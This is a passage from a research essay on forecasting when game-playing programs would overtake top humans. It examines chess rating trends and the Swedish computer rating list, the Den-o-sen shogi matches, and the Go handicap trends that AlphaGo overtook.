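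Part of the apparent slowdown may have come from an unusually high starting point. Sonas remarked that computers did unusually well against humans in 1998–2000. If good luck raised the rating for those years, the next gain would look small even if progress had not slowed. The samples were small enough for this to be possible. Koroljow's 168 games gave an average program rating of 2542, with a 95% interval from 2504 to 2579. Sonas's 742 games come to about 150 for each three-year span. With intervals of similar width, the gain of 62 points could have been anything from about 6 to about 118, or 2 to 39 points a year, which includes the old rate of 30.

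*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) reprints a 2005 interview with Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, who recalled that people used to predict that chess programs' ratings would level off at 2200. When programs passed that mark, they raised the predicted plateau to 2400 and then to 2500. Campbell thought that progress really was slowing by 2005, but saw no reason for it to stop soon.

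### The Swedish rating list

Sonas also had to explain away a large body of contrary evidence. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs from games they play against each other, on a scale meant to match the human one. By 2003 its list covered some 90,000 games. The top program passed 2600 in 1999, 2750 in 2002 and 2800 in July 2003, a rating that only two humans, Kasparov and Kramnik, had ever reached. On that scale, the best program was about to overtake Kasparov.

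The association also used 337 games against people, all Swedish players, from between 1987 and 1991 to tie its list to the human rating scale. In August 2000 its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, admitted that the best programs on the latest hardware were doing worse against humans than their ratings implied. The association compared its ratings with recent tournament games, concluded that the list was about 100 points too high and lowered every program's rating by 100.

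Sonas gives several reasons why the list drifted. A program that searches 17 moves ahead finds everything that a rival searching 15 moves ahead finds, and more, so it wins heavily. Humans don't search nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth matters less against them. Programmers could also buy older programs and play thousands of games against them to find holes in their prepared openings, which helped little against people. Humans were also learning how to play against computers, and a calibration based on games from 1991 or earlier did not reflect that.

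In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post in a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that subtracting a fixed number was the wrong way to correct the ratings. Programs shared the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same weaknesses, such as strategy. They differed mainly in how well they did one thing, so a small advantage decided game after game. Humans differ from programs and from each other in many more ways, so any single advantage matters less. On this view, the list exaggerated the differences between programs, rating the best too high and the worst too low. Tomic proposed replacing the constant 400 in the Elo formula with a value between 200 and 300 when both players were programs.

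Sonas's figures suggest an even greater stretch. He estimated that ratings on the Swedish list rose about 70 points a year, 40 from faster hardware and 30 from better software. Against humans, the gain was about 30 points a year. To shrink 70 points to 30, the constant would have to fall from 400 to about 170.

By late 2003 Sonas thought the list had become inflated again. The top programs had gained about 200 points on it in three years, but only 62 against humans. The 2000 correction was also shaky, because it relied on about 100 games from years when computers did unusually well, and more than 80% of the human opponents were rated below 2550.

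He was probably right about the inflation, but it had little effect on the date. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006 because Rybka reached 2902 on the list that year, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. If the list was still 100 points too high, Rybka was 49 points behind. At 70 points a year the crossing would have come about eight months later, and at 30 points a year about twenty months later, in early 2008.

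### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

The fifth article, *Putting his money where his stats are* (2003), contains a forecast that Sonas could test within days. Kasparov was about to play four games against X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz that showed him the board through 3D glasses. Sonas gave Kasparov a 48% chance of winning the match and Fritz a 22% chance, with a 30% chance of a draw.

Kasparov's rating was 2830. Sonas guessed that Fritz's strength relative to a top human player was about 2760, and warned that the results would be very different if the guess was badly wrong. He then adjusted Kasparov's rating by judgment, taking off 45 points partly because Kasparov's aggressive style seemed badly suited to playing computers. He also assumed that Kasparov would play 40 points worse in the third and fourth games than in the first two. Sonas had found that computers did steadily better as a one-on-one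 match went on, though not as a tournament went on, and thought human fatigue was the likely cause. He would have taken off 130 points in a fifth and sixth game.

He also gave Kasparov a 69% chance of winning at least one game and Fritz a 47% chance. These chances imply that Kasparov would win about 25% of the games and Fritz 15%, with the rest drawn, which gives Kasparov a lead of about 37 Elo points.

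The match ended 2–2, with one win each. This was almost no evidence of a balance between humans and machines, although it looked like further confirmation. If Fritz had been 100 points stronger than Sonas guessed, the same calculation would have given Kasparov a 15% chance of winning, Fritz 58%, and a draw 27%. A drawn match was therefore about as likely if Fritz was clearly stronger as it was on Sonas's own estimate.

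A year earlier, in October 2002, Ray Kurzweil had drawn the opposite lesson from Kramnik's 4–4 result against Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He predicted that programs on ordinary personal computers would routinely beat all humans within the decade, because Deep Fritz had held the world champion without Deep Blue's special chips and ordinary processors were getting faster every year. Kurzweil treated the draw as part of a rise that had lasted decades, while Sonas treated five years of draws as a new trend, which was the more natural reading of the short record alone.

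### The machines pull ahead

In October 2004 three grandmasters played three machines in Bilbao, Spain, and the machines won 8.5 to 3.5. Two of the grandmasters, Ruslan Ponomariov and Veselin Topalov, were rated above 2700. In the games those two played, the only ones Sonas would have counted, the machines scored 5.5 out of 8, which ended the run of level scores.

The next June, Michael Adams of England, ranked seventh in the world, played six games in London against Hydra, a special-purpose machine based in Abu Dhabi. Hydra won five and drew one. Two equal players who draw half their games would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, in only about 0.6% of six-game matches.

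| Event | Humans | Machines | Machines' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao, October 2004 | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | 8.5 of 12 |
| London, June 2005 | Adams | Hydra | 5.5 of 6 |
| Bilbao, November 2005 | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 8 of 12 |
| Bonn, November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 of 6 |

After the London match, it was still hard to say how far ahead the machines were. The ordinary formula gives Hydra a performance rating of about 3160 for the six games. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) includes a lower estimate from Sonas, whose method allows for the small number of games. He arrived at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue's win in 1997.

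*The Year 2005 in Review* describes the machines as increasingly dominant that year. In January, in an event not in the table, four programs played four of Indonesia's best players in Jakarta, winning thirteen games and drawing three. Ponomariov beat Fritz in the second Bilbao event on November 21, 2005. No human is known to have beaten a leading program since then under normal tournament conditions with equal starting material.

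Kramnik, still world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn at the end of 2006. The program won 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them because he overlooked a checkmate in one move. That score implies a lead of 120 Elo points for Deep Fritz, but the 95% interval runs from 15 points behind to about 310 ahead. The most famous of these matches therefore doesn't show by itself that the program was clearly stronger.

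Across the four events, the machines scored 26 points out of 36, which corresponds to a lead of about 165 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 90 to 260. The total combines results from different machines and includes some opponents rated below 2700, so the size of the lead against the very best players is less certain than the interval suggests.

In response to Adams's defeat, Levy proposed that humans should start with extra material. He thought the very strongest players could still win with an extra pawn. From 2007 Rybka played several such matches, and the grandmasters Jaan Ehlvest and Roman Dzindzichashvili both lost despite an extra pawn. In September 2008 Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, beat Rybka by 1.5 to 0.5 with an extra pawn and the first move, and by 2.5 to 1.5 when Rybka started with a lesser piece in place of a rook. Rybka won their two games without odds by 1.5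 to 0.5. As late as 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1, but Komodo started without a knight.

### Draws, preparation and hardware

The number of draws doesn't explain why Sonas missed the change. Players rated above 2700 drew 13 of their 23 games against machines at Dortmund, in Bahrain and in Kasparov's two matches in 2003. In the four events of 2004 to 2006, 16 of 36 games were drawn, a somewhat smaller share. The results of the decisive games changed far more, from five wins for each side in the earlier group to 18 for the machines and two for the humans in the later one.

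Better preparation by the human players is a more serious explanation. Kasparov had known almost nothing about Deep Blue in 1997, so organisers of the later matches gave the human more help. The Chess Programming Wiki records that ChessBase had to freeze Fritz's code several months before the Bahrain match and give Kramnik that version to practise against. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could also adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* lists a similar rule for the Deep Junior match, giving Kasparov the latest version six months ahead.

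Adams had none of this. He told Arghandewal (2005), in *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'*, that he had only 20 published games by Hydra to study, while its team had 2,000 of his. He signed the contract a month before the match and prepared intensively for about a week with the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan. But he doubted that more work would have changed much, and guessed that he might have lost 5–1 instead of 5.5–0.5.

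The Bonn match is a better test, because Kramnik had access to the program and still lost. Under the rules printed by Chess Daily News, he was to receive the final version by October 1, eight weeks before the first game, with only bug fixes allowed after that. ChessBase reports that he could also see Fritz's screen during each game while the program was playing from its stored openings. He had less time to prepare because he was playing Topalov for the world title in October, and he told Fox News that with more time he would still have a chance. But according to The Washington Times (2006), he repeatedly got the quiet positions he wanted, which were supposed to trouble computers, and Fritz played them extremely well. Preparation probably kept the earlier matches closer, but by 2006 it was no longer enough.

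Sonas had hoped that humans would go on adapting, and there was evidence that they could. Müller and Schaeffer report that David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title, lost to the program HiTech at the 1990 Aegon tournament in The Hague, an annual contest between humans and computers. He then scored 11.5 points out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 events combined. He would give up a pawn, which made the program overrate its position, and then attack its king.

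Ten years later, this style seemed to be a handicap. In *How (not) to play chess against computers* (2003), Sonas compared 30 players and found that those who often won by sacrificing material against humans did worse against computers than their ratings predicted. Kasparov and two other famous attackers played at least 200 rating points below their expected level. Sonas concluded that top players could still improve by resisting the urge to sacrifice.

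A player can make this kind of improvement only once. A grandmaster who stops sacrificing, learns to keep the position closed and insists on short matches has used up most of the available gains, while the programs keep improving. Human adaptation can therefore hide the programs' steady progress for only a few years. This would explain both the flat line in Sonas's data and its sudden end, though there are too few games to prove it.

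IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports that programmers were also learning to counter the closed positions that humans used against computers. About 18 months before the article, ChessBase had begun to add more chess knowledge to Fritz so that it would play sensibly in quiet positions. After losing to the program in Bilbao, Topalov asked, "What have you done to Fritz?" ChessBase began this work only months after Sonas finished his series, so his data could not have reflected the change.

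Kurzweil's forecast would suggest faster hardware as the explanation, and Hydra seems to support it. ChessBase reports that Hydra had 32 processors with special chess circuits and a speed of 200 million moves a second. But Deep Blue was about as fast in 1997 and only narrowly beat Kasparov. At Bilbao in 2004, Fritz ran on a notebook computer and matched Hydra's score of 3.5 out of 4. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik at about eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

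Much of the gain therefore came from better software. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik recalls running Fritz on a laptop through the games of the 1997 match while preparing for Bahrain. To his surprise, it chose slightly better moves than Deep Blue wherever judgment mattered more than calculation. Kurzweil's forecast came true before ordinary computers had caught up with Deep Blue's speed. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

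## Shogi: a few matches with professionals and a claim of statistical superiority

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The board never empties and the number of possible moves stays large, so programs took longer to become strong than in chess.

In 1996, the year before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a survey asked Japan's professionals when a computer would beat one of them. Yoshiharu Habu, then the dominant player, is said to have answered 2015, while others answered "never". Most accounts of the answers are second-hand, and in one version Habu was predicting when a computer would beat him personally. A program first beat an active male professional in March 2013, so if he meant any professional, his prediction was two years late. If he meant himself, it can't be tested, because he never played an official match against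 a program. Programs in 1996 had only just reached the level of good amateurs, so his answer was a judgment rather than a projection.

### Five matches in five years

In the first notable match, in 2007, Akira Watanabe, who held Ryuo, one of the two most prestigious titles, beat the program Bonanza. In the first Den-o-sen ("electronic king match"), in January 2012, the reigning computer champion, Bonkras, beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion who was president of the Japan Shogi Association. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship* (Takizawa, 2020) reports that Yonenaga had prepared thoroughly and played many practice games. Bonkras's author gave him a computer with the program installed, and Bonanza's author told him that programs descended from Bonanza behaved oddly if he began by moving his king.

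From 2013, the Den-o-sen matched shogi programs against active professionals every year. Each year from 2013 to 2015, five professionals played one game each, all against different programs. In each of the next two years, one professional played two games against the program Ponanza. Takizawa lists every game.

The last two matches ended 2–0, a score that corresponds to no finite Elo gap, so a line can't be fitted to the raw results. One common remedy is to add an imaginary drawn game to every year's results. The table shows the line a forecaster would have fitted after each match with this adjustment. A positive gap means the programs were ahead.

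| Year | Programs' points | Elo gap, with one draw added | Line's yearly change | Line's forecast for the next match | Date at which the line crosses parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5 of 5 | +120 | none yet | none yet | none yet |
| 2014 | 4 of 5 | +191 | +70 | 82% | about 2011 |
| 2015 | 2 of 5 | −58 | −89 | 37% | about 2015, with the humans overtaking |
| 2016 | 2 of 2 | +280 | +23 | 75% | about 2009 |
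| 2017 | 2 of 2 | +280 | +41 | no further match | about 2011 |

After the 2014 match, the trend line showed the programs well ahead and still gaining. The professionals won 3–2 in 2015, and with that result included, the line fell so steeply that it predicted the programs would score 37% in 2016 and 26% in 2017. Ponanza won all four games in those two years, which would happen less than one time in a hundred if the predicted scores had been its true chances.

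The line's reversal came from very few games. The programs won six of the ten games played in 2014 and 2015, four in the first year and two in the second. If their strength had not changed and chance alone had divided the six wins between the two years, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about half the time. A forecaster could have calculated this in April 2015 and concluded that the match was almost no evidence about the trend. That month, in *Human Shogi players still stronger than computer* on a computer chess forum, a contributor named George expected that a program would need "a few years" to beat the best player. A program did so two years later, so his guess was better than the line's.

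### What changed between the matches

The five scores also measure different things, because the organisers kept changing the rules.

Hardware was unrestricted in 2013. *Computer Shogi Outscores Active Professionals* (2013) reports that the team behind GPS Shogi linked about 700 computers, mostly iMacs, to play Hiroyuki Miura, who had finished second in the top league. Miura had the upper hand early on but gradually lost momentum, according to The Japan Times' *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013), and GPS Shogi won. From 2014 every program had to run on one computer of a standard model, which should have weakened the programs, yet their score rose from 3.5 to 4. A trend fitted to these two results combines the effects of better software and weaker hardware, and the scores don't show how large either effect was.

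In 2013 each developer decided whether to give the opponent a copy of the program. From 2014 the organisers lent every professional the program in advance for practice, and the developer could not improve it afterwards. Kramnik had a similar advantage over Fritz, but each shogi professional played a single game and so needed to exploit a weakness only once.

Each side had four hours of thinking time in 2013, five in 2014 and 2015, eight over two days in 2016, and five again in 2017. The professional Kazuki Kimura explained in a lecture called *My Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers had thought hard about what suited the human and settled on five hours, because three seemed a little short and six would be tiring.

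Thinking time may have a large effect on how well professionals play. Yamashita (2014), in *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis*, used programs to judge the quality of champions' moves and found that they played about 100 Elo points worse in one-day title games than in two-day ones. By that measure, the two-day format helped Takayuki Yamasaki in 2016, though he lost both games to Ponanza. It is hard to say how much it helped, because Ponanza also had more time.

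The largest break in the scores came when the format changed. Through 2015 the score was an average over five programs of unequal strength, and after that it was Ponanza's alone. A line through all five years therefore tracks the average program at first and the best program at the end.

Taken separately, Ponanza's record shows no reversal in 2015. It won its single game in each of 2013, 2014 and 2015, and all four of its games in 2016 and 2017. Relying on the best performer is risky, as the collapse of WChess between two Harvard Cups showed, but the case for relying on Ponanza is stronger. In the World Computer Shogi Championship, where programs play each other, it finished second in 2013 and 2014 and first in 2015 and 2016. Its seven wins out of seven in the 2015 final were the first perfect score in ten years.

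### How the professionals won in 2015

The three professionals who won in 2015 were Shintaro Saito, Takuya Nagase and Chikara Akutsu. Two of them won because of flaws in the particular programs they faced.

Nagase's opponent, Selene, had an error in its list of legal moves. When a pawn, bishop or rook reaches the far end of the board, the player may promote it to a stronger piece. Declining is legal but almost never useful, so a programmer may leave the option out to save time. Nagase, who had discovered the fault in practice, moved a bishop without promoting it and gave check. Selene did not recognise the move and lost by making an illegal reply that left its king under attack. Kindai University uses the game in programming lecture slides to warn students not to forget such moves.

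Akutsu lured AWAKE into dropping a captured bishop deep in his own territory, where he could trap it. An amateur had already beaten AWAKE with the same trick in a public challenge. The program's developer resigned after 21 moves.

If the programs had won these two games, the score would have been 4–1, as in 2014, and the line would have kept rising by about 35 points a year instead of falling sharply. But Nagase had a good position anyway and might have won without the error, so this shows only how much a single game could matter in a five-game match.

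The professionals still deserve credit, because they had to find the flaws, and a program with a known weakness is easier to beat. But the result measured how well five people could prepare against five frozen programs, not whether the programs' general strength had stopped rising, and a developer can repair a missing move in an afternoon. The loan also doesn't fully explain the result, since the professionals had the programs in advance in 2014 too and lost 4–1. They may have since learned to use them better.

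### The Society declares its goal achieved

To mark its fiftieth anniversary in 2010, the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main association of computer scientists, had started a project to build a program that could beat a top professional. That October its system, Akara 2010, which chose moves by combining the outputs of four programs, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, who held a women's title.

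Five years later, in October 2015, the Society ended the project. Matsubara (2015), who chaired the project's committee, explained why in *Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project*. According to an analysis, programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015, meaning that a program would probably win more games than it lost over many games, though not every game. He regretted that no top professional had played a program since the project began, but judged that the project had in effect met its aim.

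By this definition a program has caught up once it is even slightly past parity, because a small lead will show if the two sides play enough games. The claim is much weaker than clear superiority, but it still needs evidence about the top professionals, and Matsubara offered none of his own. He gave no ratings, number of games or margin of error. For the analysis he cited an article by Yoshiyuki Kotani on whether programs had reached the human top, from the August 2014 issue of the Society's magazine. That article is too early to contain a measurement made in February 2015, so the February date was either a projection from earlier results or came from a later analysis that he did not cite.

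Match results gave the claim little support. In the three Den-o-sen matches from 2013 to 2015, the programs won nine games, lost five and drew one. They scored 63% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 95 Elo, with a 95% interval from roughly 70 behind to 330 ahead. Two equal sides would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 42% of the time.

The opponents were also not the top professionals. In a footnote, Matsubara describes a top professional as someone who has held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryuo, for several years or more. None of the fifteen players met that description at the time. Only one of them, Masayuki Toyoshima, appears among the ten highest Elo ratings that Yamashita calculated for professionals in June 2014, and he was the only professional who won that year. Habu led the list with 1983 points, 210 more than the player in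 tenth place. Most of the fifteen were rated below tenth place, so a 95-point lead over the group would still leave the average program more than 100 points behind Habu, with an expected score of about one third against him. Ponanza may have been much stronger than the average program, but it had played only three games.

Ratings from other sources looked better for the programs. Yamashita notes that on Shogi Club 24, a website where people and programs play fast games, the highest human rating reached 3312 in 2012, while Ponanza reached 3453 in 2013. The 141-point difference gives Ponanza an expected score of 69%. But the site's best human at fast games was not necessarily the best in the world at five-hour games, and peak ratings favour players who had a lucky run.

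His study also offers a way to place Habu on the same scale. He had Bonanza check each move from the fortieth on, as long as neither side was far ahead, and averaged how much worse the player's choices were than its own. Among amateurs with known ratings on the site, a smaller average error went with a higher rating along a nearly straight line:

rating = 4620 − 3148 × average error

Habu's title games gave him a rating of 3246, 207 points below Ponanza's peak. But the amateur games used to set the line were from 2003 and 2004, when the site's ratings were lower. The top human rating rose by about 300 points between June 2004 and 2012. If that rise was inflation rather than improvement, Habu's 3246 would be worth about 3550 on the later scale, about 100 points above Ponanza's peak.

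Yamashita did not use his method to settle the question, and he argued against doing so. A program checking its own games would find no mistakes, and it might find too few in another program's games, since programs may choose similar moves for similar reasons. His method rated the program NineDayFever at 3793, but its rating from games against other programs was 3316, and he considered the higher figure inflated. He ended by hoping for a match between Habu and a program.

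Researchers' opinion quickly moved in the same direction as the Society's. In June 2014 Takizawa described programs as close to the level of top professionals. By October 2015 his earlier history of the championship described the best programs as equal to the best humans. Professionals had won the 2015 Den-o-sen between those dates. The researchers were right to treat that result as weak evidence, but they had no strong evidence in the programs' favor.

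### Ponanza against the Meijin

The closest thing to a test came in 2017, when Ponanza played Amahiko Sato. Sato held the Meijin title, which he had won from Habu the year before, and had qualified for the match by winning a tournament among professionals. Ponanza won the first game on April 1 and the second on May 20.

A 2–0 score proves little by itself, since a two-game match between equal players ends 2–0 half the time if there are no draws. Sato's practice games are more informative. *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, a JapanesePod101 Japanese lesson based on the news, reports that he had borrowed Ponanza and played it more than 150 times, winning almost none of the games. If he scored 10 points in 150 games, Ponanza's lead would be about 460 Elo points. The lead under match conditions was probably smaller, because people experiment in practice and often play fast, but 150 bad results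 are much harder to attribute to luck than two. Sato said afterwards that the program was beyond the level of today's players.

The result fits the Society's claim but doesn't confirm its date. A program that was far ahead in 2017 could have drawn level in early 2015, or a year earlier or later. Programs were also improving so fast that Ponanza was no longer the champion when it finished the match, because elmo had won the 2017 World Computer Shogi Championship between the two games.

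Sato did not meet the Society's definition of a top professional either. Meijin was his first major title, and he had held it for less than a year when the match began. Habu did meet the definition, but he never played Ponanza. The argument that Ponanza was stronger than Habu is that Sato had beaten Habu in a title match and then lost to Ponanza. Such indirect comparisons are reasonable when the gaps in strength are large, and the practice games suggest that the gap between Ponanza and Sato was large.

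The 2017 match was the last Den-o-sen. Across the nineteen games from 2013 to 2017, the programs won thirteen, lost five and drew one. If the two sides were equally strong, a result at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur almost 10% of the time, so the series as a whole does not show clear superiority. Ponanza's seven straight wins meet that standard, with a 95% interval for its expected score that starts at 59%, but this calculation selects the most successful program after the results were known.

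## Go: a steady trend overtaken by AlphaGo

In March 2013, when a program first beat an active male shogi professional, the best Go programs still needed a four-stone head start to have a chance against a leading Go professional. A year later, people who knew the field guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat the world's best player, but AlphaGo did it in 2016.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) puts the number of possible moves at more than 250 in some positions, compared with about 40 in chess. The bigger obstacle for programs was judging who was ahead. A chess program can estimate this by adding up the values of the pieces, but a Go stone's value depends almost entirely on the other stones.

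Around 2005 programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search to avoid the problem. The program plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and spends more time on the moves that do well. Programs improved quickly and could now make good use of faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had helped them little between about 2000 and 2006.

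### Handicaps, grades and server ranks

Amateur Go ranks run, from weakest to strongest, from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game, about one for each amateur grade between the two players.

People could measure programs that lost every equal game, and so had no measurable Elo gap, by giving them more handicap stones until they started to win.

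Taiwan's Ing Foundation used this method for its computer Go prizes. The year's best program played three young trainee professionals, and the prize grew as the handicap shrank. Programs won at 17 stones in 1991, at 15 and 13 in 1995 and at 11 in 1997, but never at nine. The prize for winning without a handicap, worth more than a million US dollars, was still unclaimed when the sponsorship ended. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated from these results that programs improved by a little under one stone a year, with long pauses and sudden jumps.

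Other early data are worse. Grace reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that estimates from before programs played on internet servers are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. On the website computer-go.info, the history of computer Go puts the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, while the graph puts the winner of that year's Ing prize at about 6 kyu. At one grade a year, the difference is five years of progress.

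The data improved when programs began to play regularly on KGS, an internet server that ranks players by their results. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the program Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Grace described Zen's progress as close to one dan a year and found a similar rate for other programs on the server.

KGS ranks differ from tournament ranks. Readers of the 2012 post argued that 5 dan on KGS was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments, and its author came to accept this as reasonable. The difference doesn't affect the rate of progress, but it lowers the starting point by two grades and so delays the predicted date by two years.

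### John Tromp's bet

In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked people in computer Go when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who then played at 1 kyu, thought their answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

They settled the bet in London in late December 2010, with the match shortened to seven games. Tromp beat Many Faces of Go in the first four. In January 2012 he lost 3–1 to Zen over the internet, in a match that American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) called a rerun of the first.

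Tromp's prediction was therefore right by about a year, partly through luck. Zen was already the stronger program in 2010, but its author had kept it out of the match. Tromp had also improved by two grades, from 1 kyu to 2 dan, since making the bet. A program takes about two years to improve that much, which is longer than the margin by which he won.

### Extending one dan a year

By 2014 the trend on KGS was well known. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs were gaining about one dan a year. He wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years in a 2014 interview with Wired magazine.

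The predicted date depends on how many grades separate 6 dan from the champion. Professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones, so counting amateur 7 dan and each of the nine professional grades as full steps, which gives ten, overstates the gap. Computer-go.info assumes that each professional grade is worth a third of a stone, which makes a 9-dan professional equal to an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, a program at 6 dan in 2012 was three stones short, and a gain of one dan a year would have closed the gap by 2015. If the program's KGS rank was two grades too high, the date would be 2017.

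Handicap games against professionals give a second estimate. In computer-go.info's list of matches between humans and programs, MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. The website's graph counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½, which puts MoGo at about 0.2 dan (8⅔ − 8½) and Zen at 5.5 dan (9 − 3½), a gain of about 1.5 stones a year.

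Then the handicap stopped shrinking. Programs beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap again in 2013, 2014 and 2015, but not with three stones. The table shows when a program was forecast to be ready to play a 9-dan professional without a handicap, depending on which results the forecaster used.

| Evidence for the rate | Stones gained per year | Date of equal games with a 9-dan professional |
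|---|---|---|
| Handicap games, August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.5 | 2014 |
| Zen's KGS rank, applied from March 2012 | 1 | 2015 |
| Handicap games, August 2008 to March 2015 | 0.8 | 2019 |
| Handicap games, March 2012 to March 2015 | 0 | never |

Each of these handicap results is only a game or two, and some of the 9-dan professionals, who keep that grade for life, had won their major titles decades earlier. The pause may therefore be partly chance. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on the program Fuego, also wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower over the past few years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" but gave no date.

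Some forecasters expected an earlier date. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016) reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Michael Bowling, who had led work on computer poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. In January 2015, Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* described Go programs as not yet superhuman "but getting close". However, the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) reports that AI researchers usually expected it to take close to a decade, though Brundage points out that no one had surveyed them properly.

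### AlphaGo's three matches

DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced on January 27, 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, the previous October. Two more matches followed, and all three were without handicap.

| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional and winner of many world titles | won 4–1 |
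| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | won 3–0 |

If the guesses by Bostrom and Coulom are taken to mean 2024, a decade after they were made, AlphaGo beat Lee eight years early and Ke seven years early. Yamashita's date of 2015 was a year too early for the win over Lee.

None of the three matches alone shows that AlphaGo was clearly superior. These games could not be drawn, so the 95% interval for AlphaGo's win rate follows directly from its wins and losses. The lower bound is 48% for the match with Fan, 28% for Lee and 29% for Ke, all below 50%. AlphaGo won 12 of the 13 games overall, which gives a lower bound of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. But DeepMind improved the program between matches and the opponents differed in strength, so the combined record does not measure how strong any one version was against any one player.

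*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives another argument that AI had overtaken the best human players by 2017. In October of that year, DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke played in May. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the new one should win more than half. This assumes that results between programs carry over to games against humans, which the Swedish chess list shows is risky. But 11% is a low threshold for a program that had won all three of its games against him.

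The match with Fan gave forecasters little evidence about how AlphaGo would do against Lee. Fan had also won two of five informal games at faster speeds, and Lee was more than two stones stronger than Fan on computer-go.info's scale. At one stone a year, AlphaGo would have needed over two years to make up the difference, but it had five months. Brundage nevertheless gave it "a very good chance", partly by extrapolating from DeepMind's measurements of how the program improved with more computing power.

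### A new method or a bigger budget

AlphaGo came earlier than the trend suggested partly because it could evaluate a position directly, while earlier Go programs could do so only by playing games out from it. DeepMind trained one neural network to propose good moves and another to estimate which side would win from a given position. The training used games by strong human players on the KGS Go server, then games the program played against itself. AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search, and Brundage notes that it beat all existing programs even with the search switched off.

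One argument that AlphaGo broke the trend is that Zen's results from 2009 to 2012 did not measure what these networks would add. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a wider conclusion, writing that the progress in Go confirmed predictions he had made in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance suddenly, according to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

Brundage attributed much more of the jump to money and effort. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 processors and no graphics chips, which are well suited to running neural networks. A version of AlphaGo with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind's largest version had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and the extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200, which is amateur strength, to well over 3000, which is professional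 strength.

That is about 100 points for each doubling of the number of graphics chips, close to the figure Grace reported in 2013 for older Go programs. The gain varied from step to step. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) described DeepMind's results as exponential growth in hardware producing linear or slower growth in Elo.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan had 1,202 processors, while Brundage found no other program of the time with more than about 36. That is about a 33-fold increase, or five doublings. If processing power doubles every two years, it equals ten years of ordinary hardware progress, not counting the graphics chips. The only other program Brundage knew to use graphics chips was Facebook's, which had up to 64 of them but only eight ordinary processors. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs and small university groups had written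 most of the earlier programs. A trend that allowed for hardware and team size would have missed by less than eight years, but no one had published one.

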